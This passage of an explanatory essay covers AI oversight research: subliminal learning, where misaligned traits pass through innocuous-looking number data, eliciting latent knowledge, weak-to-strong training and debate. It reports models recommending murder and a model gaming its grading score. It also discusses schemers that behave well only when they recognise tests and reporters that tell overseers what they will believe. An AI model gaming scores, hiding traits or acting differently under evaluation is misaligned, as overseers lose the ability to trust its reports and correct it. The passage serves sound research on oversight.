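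Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without altering any images. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of new photographs correctly, and used it to label the 50,000 training photographs. He then trained a second network only on the 18,768 photographs that the first had labelled wrongly, using those wrong labels. The second network still classified 49.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. As a possible explanation, Engstrom and colleagues suggest that if the first network tends to label green pictures as frogs, even its mistakes teach the second network to associate green with frogs.

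In another of Wallace's tests, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained only on those pictures and labels then recognised 91% of handwritten digits. A person inspecting the mislabelled pictures would not expect them to teach a network to do this.

### A preference for owls passed on in numbers

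In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models. Developers often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model to copy the teacher's abilities cheaply. Cloud's team found that the student can also pick up traits the output never mentions, and called this subliminal learning.

Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning* describes how researchers instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls. They then asked this copy, the teacher, to continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any reply that was not a list of one to ten whole numbers below 1,000. Next, they fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, meaning they trained it further on them. They asked the resulting model, the student, what its favourite animal was.

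After training on numbers the teacher wrote, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on lists of numbers does not by itself produce the preference. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

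More worrying traits can spread in the same way, as the team found with a misaligned teacher, one that gave harmful answers its developers would not want. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the student still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. One student recommended murder to a user who complained about their husband.

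A person who reads a list such as "214, 753, 682" sees no sign of owls or murder. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that had generated the numbers could not identify the associated trait "better than chance".

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering missed some meaningful references to the traits. The best evidence against this is that the effect appears mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model. If the numbers contained a coded reference to owls, students built on a different model should be able to learn from it too.

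### Why the starting model matters

Cloud's team also proved a theorem about a student that starts with the same parameters as the teacher had before its own training. If the student takes one small training step towards copying the teacher's output, whatever that output is about, the step cannot move the student's parameters against the change that gave the teacher its trait, and it nearly always moves them at least partly in the same direction.

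A model with two adjustable numbers, *p* and *q*, shows why. Both start at 0. The model's replies to number questions depend on *p* + *q*, and its preference for owls depends on *q* alone. A developer creates an owl-loving teacher by raising *q* to 1, which also raises *p* + *q* to 1. The student starts with both numbers at 0 and learns to give the same replies to number questions, so its *p* + *q* has to rise to 1. Training raises *p* and *q* equally, because they affect the replies equally, and each ends at 0.5. The student is halfway to the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data included nothing about owls. In a model with different starting values, the adjustable numbers that control replies to number questions may have no connection with owls.

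The theorem applies to a teacher that has itself been trained, so it does not directly cover one that was only instructed to love owls. It also covers only a single training step, while real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* reports that in a small image network, the student's steps stayed weakly aligned with the teacher's trait throughout training.

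In small networks, a student can learn from a teacher that differs from it in some respects. In *Learning Through Noise* (2026), Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs unrelated to that task. The student learned only to match those extra outputs on pictures of random noise, and could then recognise digits it had never seen. It still learned, though less well, when its inner layers had a different random start, provided there were enough extra outputs. It could also learn with a different design. But with a different final layer for naming digits, it did no better than guessing.

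Using a different starting model does not fully protect language models either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

### Replications and competing explanations

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. They found the effect for more animals than Cloud's team had in such models, but small changes in training could remove it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it leaves the original model unchanged and learns a compact correction to it. A setting called the rank limits the correction's complexity. A preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8 and a preference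 for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never passed. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. In one test, the researchers trained a student with a system prompt stating that its name was Qwen. When they asked it about animals with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in 50.4% of its replies. Without the prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A developer who tests a model without the system prompt used in deployment could easily miss a trait like this.

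Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, but other evidence suggests that it is more general. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers biased the teacher by adding a fixed pattern to its internal state instead of instructing it, and the trait passed to the student even when they fine-tuned the whole model. The GPT-4.1 results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published the details of its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA was responsible.

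Researchers also disagree about how the numbers carry the trait. A language model produces text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. Zur and colleagues propose that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the effect to the few places where the teacher and student would choose different tokens. When they left those tokens out of training, the effect vanished. Brockers and colleagues estimate that such tokens make up about 5% of the total.

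According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, telling the teacher model to love owls has much the same effect as adding one fixed pattern to its internal state, and the student learns a similar pattern. This is compatible with Schrodi's finding, since the student could learn the pattern from the few tokens on which the models differ.

### Recovering the trait from the data

Hu and colleagues have shown that software can sometimes find a trait that a model cannot identify by reading the data. If a teacher model generated numbers under the instruction "you love cats", in theory no other instruction makes those numbers as likely. Their method, SALVE, therefore searches for the instruction that best predicts the data. It first finds a string of numerical values that acts as an instruction, then has the model put those values into words. It builds the wording one sentence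 at a time, keeping the versions that predict the data best.

SALVE named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also had the model put numerical values into words did so in seven runs, and seven versions of standard search methods never did. SALVE can be seen as a way to elicit knowledge from a model, because it recovers information that the model does not output when someone simply shows it the numbers.

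The method also found traits in data even when training on that data had no effect on the student. When the researchers changed how they trained the student, some models that had not acquired the trait before did so. A developer therefore cannot conclude from one student's normal behavior that its training data is clean.

SALVE has so far worked best in simple cases. The main tests used four animals and one model, which served as both the teacher and the tool for searching the data. The search was less reliable when the researchers biased the teacher through its internal state. A developer who collects text from the internet may not know which model wrote it, and therefore which model to use for the search.

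### Checking data, behaviour and origins

Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In November, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that poisoned data with little effect on its own can matter once developers add clean data, so checking each dataset separately is not enough.

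Developers can also test the trained model instead of inspecting its data, but knowing what to test for is harder than with a medical model. A hospital knows what a cancer model is meant to predict and can wait for the diagnoses. A developer who trains on another model's output may not know which trait to look for, and a question about favourite animals would not reveal a tendency to recommend violence. The effect of the hidden signal is often easier to recognise, however, since advice to commit murder is plainly harmful, while a cancer prediction may need a biopsy to confirm. The difficulty is asking the right question under the right conditions, such as with the system prompt that users will have.

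Cloud's team says safety evaluations may need to look beyond behaviour to "the origins of models and training data" and the processes that created them, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Nature Asia reports that the team also suggests monitoring what happens inside a model. The researchers acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that it is not yet clear how more complex ones might spread.

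Records of where data came from would help even a developer who cannot find the signal. If a teacher turns out to be misaligned, the developer can identify every later model trained on its output, then test those models or retrain them without that data. Oskar Hollinsworth, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR.AI who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he considers accidents of this kind more likely than deliberate misuse at the largest AI companies. Records are well suited to accidents because a company that generates its own training data can note which model produced it. They help less against an attacker who publishes data under a false description.

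## Proposals for supervising systems that perceive more than their overseers

Even when a model's training data is well documented, someone still has to judge what the model does. Scalable oversight is the study of ways to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. Proposals include teaching people what a system has learned, training the system to report it, training a strong system on a weaker supervisor's labels, and having two systems argue in front of a judge.

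### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program learned

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal state, and that a position shows more of the concept the further the network's state for it lies along that direction. They looked for directions that involve as few of the state's numbers as possible and help explain a whole sequence of moves. They then kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that another program could learn and use.

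They also tested whether AlphaZero uses directions of this kind or only encodes them. When they pushed the internal state along the direction for a concept that people had already named, AlphaZero solved more puzzles that required that concept. Researchers have not managed such a direct test for race in chest X-rays.

For each of three or four new concepts, each grandmaster solved four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved four more puzzles on the same concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

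| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice possible, so the detour is useful even though it seems to waste time. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

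Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 afterwards. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, a gain that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50. But the researchers acknowledge that difficulty may have varied, and the study had no comparison group that attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards. We can also infer little from four of the world's best players about how well anyone else would learn.

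Even after the lesson, the grandmasters disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half the puzzles. Since AlphaZero is the stronger player, a disagreement usually suggests that the grandmaster is wrong, so the lesson did not equip them to check the program. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell a patient's sex from the retina were in the same position with Google's larger network. The search also favours concepts that are simple to represent and easy to teach, so it could miss the features that overseers would find hardest to learn.

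Schut and colleagues hope that systems for diagnosing cancer could teach doctors in a similar way. A mistaken lesson would be harder to detect in medicine than in chess, which the researchers chose partly because its answers are easy to check.

### Training a model to report what it has detected

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out a different approach in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The Alignment Research Center published the report, and its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the main difficulty as learning to translate between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

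The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the predicted camera image still appears to show it. The developers therefore add a "reporter", a component that reads the internal state and answers questions about it. They train the reporter on cases in which people are sure of the right answer.

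Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports whether the diamond is there according to the system's internal state. *Core assumptions of ELK* describes a human simulator, which reports whether people will believe that the diamond is there. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and the training cases include no such situations.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to write reports on pancreatic CT scans, and radiologists grade the reports. The model's internal state contains a sign of early cancer that radiologists cannot see, like the one REDMOD may detect.

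| Scan | Direct translator's report | Human simulator's report | Report the radiologists grade as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tumour | Tumour | Tumour | Tumour |
| Healthy pancreas | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Hidden sign of cancer | Possible cancer | Normal | Normal |

On the first two scans, the reporters receive the same grades. On the third, the radiologists mark the accurate report as a false alarm, so training favours the human simulator. More careful grading would not help, because the radiologists are already reading the scan as well as they can. The hospital could solve the problem by grading reports against later diagnoses, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu were concerned with questions for which no such answer would become available.

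In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, but also gives a counterexample to each main type of proposal.

One type of proposal would reward a reporter whose answers change when the system's internal state changes. The human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a convincing picture of one, so it should earn less reward. But a reporter could earn the reward dishonestly by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that people would consider possible.

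Another proposal is to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the input changes gradually. If a tumour became fainter from one CT scan to the next, a direct translator's answers would change gradually, while a human simulator's would jump from "tumour" to "normal" at the point where radiologists stop seeing it. But a system might store information in a form like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, and a direct translator's answers would then jump too.

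A third type would train the reporter to give answers that help a second AI system with another task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. But the reporter could instead pass information to the second system through its choice of words, much as lists of numbers carried hidden traits in subliminal learning.

These counterexamples are imagined, so a proposal that fails one might still work on real models. The Alignment Research Center sets this high standard because it wants a method that works even in the worst case. The approach also assumes that the system has the information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models often do: they can estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found directions in their internal states that track whether a statement is true.

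*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under supervision of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then asking it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. For CT scans, the grades might come from students, specialists and biopsies. The model could learn how the approved answer changes as the grading improves, and continue the trend. It could instead learn only to imitate better and better radiologists, none of whom can see the hidden sign. The biopsies would guard against this, but many other tasks have no equivalent.

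### Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

A model might also learn to do a task well in spite of its supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they call the ceiling. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

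*share recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)*.

In one test the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that identified 56.6% of photographs correctly. A student that used a newer network reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and the student's accuracy with correct labels, or 41.5%. A second student, which used a less capable network, was less accurate at 60.7% but recovered a larger share of its gap, 57.8%, because it reached only 63.7% with correct labels.

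A student can do better than the labels it learns from, the researchers argue, because the larger model has already learned most of what the task requires and the labels only have to indicate which task to do. How much better it does depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. The student did much better than its labels when the researchers flipped them at random, because it could find no pattern in the mistakes, but it hardly improved on its supervisor when the mistakes followed a pattern it could easily copy.

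Radiologists who cannot see a feature make systematic errors. If they label every scan with a hidden sign of cancer as normal, a model trained on their labels will learn to ignore that sign. Labels from radiologists who see the sign but sometimes forget to record it would be better for training.

Burns and colleagues tried the method on language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when the supervisor was nearly as capable as the student. The students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. This is the most worrying result because developers use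 such predictions to train chatbots.

The researchers had more success when they rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. The student's training target became

*(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no*.

Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% chance that the answer is yes, while the student's prediction favours yes. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so training now pushes the student towards yes. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the formula strengthens the student's prediction whether it is right or wrong, so it helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

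It also nearly stopped working when the supervisor was easy to imitate. The researchers added the supervisor's answer to each question in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share recovered fell to 0.2% with ordinary training and 4.6% with the confidence reward. The student had become a human simulator, with the small model in the role of the human. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will be very good at predicting what people think, which could make them more like this student than like those in the main experiments. The human writing the models learned from may also have included answers to many of the language tasks, but it could not have included knowledge that no person has.

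Later research has supported some of these concerns. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that in the image test, the share recovered fell steadily as the ability gap between supervisor and student grew. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical limits on the student's errors that depend on how accurate the supervisor is and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. It also showed that training the student for too long makes it copy the supervisor's mistakes.

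In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported much higher figures. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days on the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small language models. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%, for about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement did not carry over to a production model. Anthropic also reports that Claude sometimes raised its score without solving the problem, in ways the researchers had not anticipated.

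Claude could improve its methods because a server scored each attempt, but calculating the share recovered requires the correct labels, and an overseer who had those labels would not need a weak supervisor. The experiment is still useful if a method developed on tasks with known answers also works on tasks without them, though the disappointing result with the production model is a reason for caution. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an August 2026 follow-up in which Claude also had scores to work with, because it trained models to do better on public tests for faults such as deception.

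A supervisor who cannot give the right label may still be able to give useful criticism. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model commented on a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revised them. This improved its results on reasoning and instruction-following tests, provided the comments were good. A radiologist could point out that a report ignores a patient's weight loss without knowing whether the patient has cancer. But she could not criticise how the model interpreted a feature she cannot see, so that criticism would have to come from another system that can detect the feature.

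### Debate before a judge who sees a few pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems criticise each other. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. The researchers' central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth, even about matters the judge could not have worked out alone. They compare the judge to a novice watching two experts play the board game Go, who can't evaluate their moves but can count the points at the end.

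Researchers tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network they had trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. Both debaters had the whole picture, but the judge received only the pixels they revealed. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time from the digit's strokes, and could not misrepresent it.

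| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After a debate | After a debate in which the liar need not name a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Part of the improvement probably came from showing the judge well-chosen pixels, which an honest adviser could have done without an opponent. The result also depended on the debate's rules, since the last column shows that the liar did far better when it did not have to commit to one false digit. Even when it had to commit, it could often pass off a five as an eight, because the honest debater needed to show the judge a dark spot where an eight would have a stroke, but the rules allowed only pixels from the strokes. A search program chose the moves, and the researchers decided in advance which side would be honest, so the experiment did not test whether training makes debaters honest.

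A few pixels can settle a debate about a digit because each one rules out some of the alternatives. The signals for race and insurance type in chest X-rays were spread over the whole image, and a debate about such a signal would be much harder to judge. Suppose an X-ray has 1,000 small patches, and each one multiplies the odds of a disease by 1.003. Together they multiply the odds by about 20. If the probability of disease starts at 50%, the whole image raises it to 95%, but six patches raise it only to 50.4%. In a real image some patches would lower the odds, so the dishonest debater could choose six of those.

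Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence, and the other could challenge any part of the summary. Suppose the first debater claims that the average brightness of a 512 × 512 pixel image is 120. If the second disagrees, the first must give the average for each half of the image, and the second says which of the two averages is wrong. They then divide that half in the same way, and after 18 rounds they reach a single pixel, which the judge can check without having to take in the whole image.

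This works because an average is built up by simple addition. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether the procedure gives the right result when evidence combines in more complicated ways. They also point out that people often struggle to judge arguments from many pieces of weak evidence.

A neural network's score is also the result of a long series of simple calculations. Two debaters could in principle use the same procedure to convince a judge that a network gave a scan a score of 0.8, but this would not establish that a score of 0.8 means cancer. To argue that, one debater would have to cite results, such as 100 cancers among 1,000 earlier patients with similar scores, and the other could dispute a particular patient's record. Such a debate could help an overseer check a validation study, but someone would still have to carry out the study.

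Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that debates of one or two turns in earlier research did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about long texts. The paper's own debates were longer, let debaters quote from the text, and let the judge respond after each turn, and they did help. A quotation works well as evidence because the judge can understand it, whereas a judge would learn nothing from seeing a patch of an X-ray that contains an imperceptible feature.

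*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes another application of debate to images, in which Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier. In 2026, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* still listed combining debate with its own method as future work.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Overseers in medicine have often managed without any of these proposals because they could compare predictions with later diagnoses. Some of the work that developers want from more capable systems can also be checked against later results. If a system writes a program to sort a company's invoices, the company will soon find out whether it works. Burns and colleagues give a harder example, in which a system writes a million lines of complicated code. People would want to know whether the code is safe to run and whether the system answers questions about it honestly. A hidden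 weakness might not show until an attacker used it, and by then the company might have replaced the system several times.

A capable system might also change the result people use to judge it. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes the original report's warning that some plans would tamper with cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. REDMOD cannot alter a biopsy. Its flags can influence which cancers doctors find, but hospitals can correct for that because the model does not control the tests.

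In the Karolinska trial, MRI provided a way to look for tumours that did not rely on the mammogram. Some work by more capable systems can also be checked independently. For example, a simple program can verify each step of a mathematical proof that no person can follow. But for much other work, the most practical check is another AI system, which may make the same mistakes. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of faults, only 1% of faults will get past both, but nearly 10% may get past two copies of a model with the same miss rate.

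*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that its models are not capable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The argument assumed that AI systems used inside the company would be overseen at least as well as its employees are. The reviewers reply that supervising AI systems differs from supervising employees because AI systems work faster, produce more than people can realistically read, and may have narrow skills that exceed their overseers' understanding. They add that commercial pressure favours weaker oversight, and that ordinary oversight has failed to prevent severe harm in human organisations too.

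Medicine can tolerate unexplained predictions partly because doctors can limit the damage from a mistake. A wrong flag at Karolinska led to an unnecessary scan and sometimes a tissue sample. Developers can also limit damage by having a system propose changes to a program that people can test and undo, but they cannot undo the publication of confidential data. When the possible harm is severe enough, even a very good test record offers little reassurance. If a system does nothing dangerous in 1,000 tests, its true rate of dangerous actions could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 in a million tasks.

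Most of the medical models also do a single narrow job. REDMOD turns a CT scan into one risk score, so testing it on a few hundred patients can give a rough idea of how well it works. A general-purpose system may both write code and give financial advice, and doing the first well is little evidence that it will do the second well. A company could follow London's rule and approve a general system for one tested use at a time, but it would lose much of the convenience that makes such a system attractive.

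The comparison is weakest if a system can recognise when people are testing it. An imaging model may do worse at a new hospital, but it applies the same calculation to a scan whether or not the scan is part of a trial. A more capable system could behave well in tests and differently in use. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and never breaks its developers' rules in those, but breaks them in 2% of all other tasks. In 10,000 tests the developers would count about 20 violations and conclude that the rate was 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. Larger tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong number. Burns and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their plan explicitly assumes that models fresh from their initial training will not have long-term goals.

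People who think medicine's methods carry over can accept most of this, but they would reply that developers can monitor a model in use, as hospitals do. If developers check randomly chosen real tasks after the work is done, a system cannot easily behave well only for the check. Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable process can justify belief, and their argument does not depend on the process being simple. Anthropic's report also offers some support, since it concludes that automated research is already practical on problems where results can be graded.

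On the opposing view, the main problem is that medicine's methods need someone to eventually find out the truth by a route the system cannot influence, which may not be possible for the most serious questions about capable systems. Randomly checking ordinary work would not help if reviewers could not recognise a hidden fault in front of them. Burns and colleagues also argue that a single failure to control a superhuman system could be catastrophic, whereas a hospital learns about a model's faults after the model has failed some patients.

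This objection is convincing for systems that act on their own in many settings, but much less so for systems that do one measurable task and whose mistakes people can reverse. The same model can belong to either group, depending on what its owner allows it to do.

Medical imaging could also help test these proposals. Researchers could train a report-writing model on radiologists' grades, using old CT scans from patients whose later diagnoses are known. They could then add a reporter, a confidence reward or a debate, and count how often the model warned of cancers that the radiologists had missed. The later diagnoses would show whether the model had learned to report what it detected or only what radiologists would believe. If a method failed this test, that would be strong evidence against using it where outcomes can't be checked later. Success would be more limited evidence, because a model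 that reads scans has no incentive to mislead anyone.
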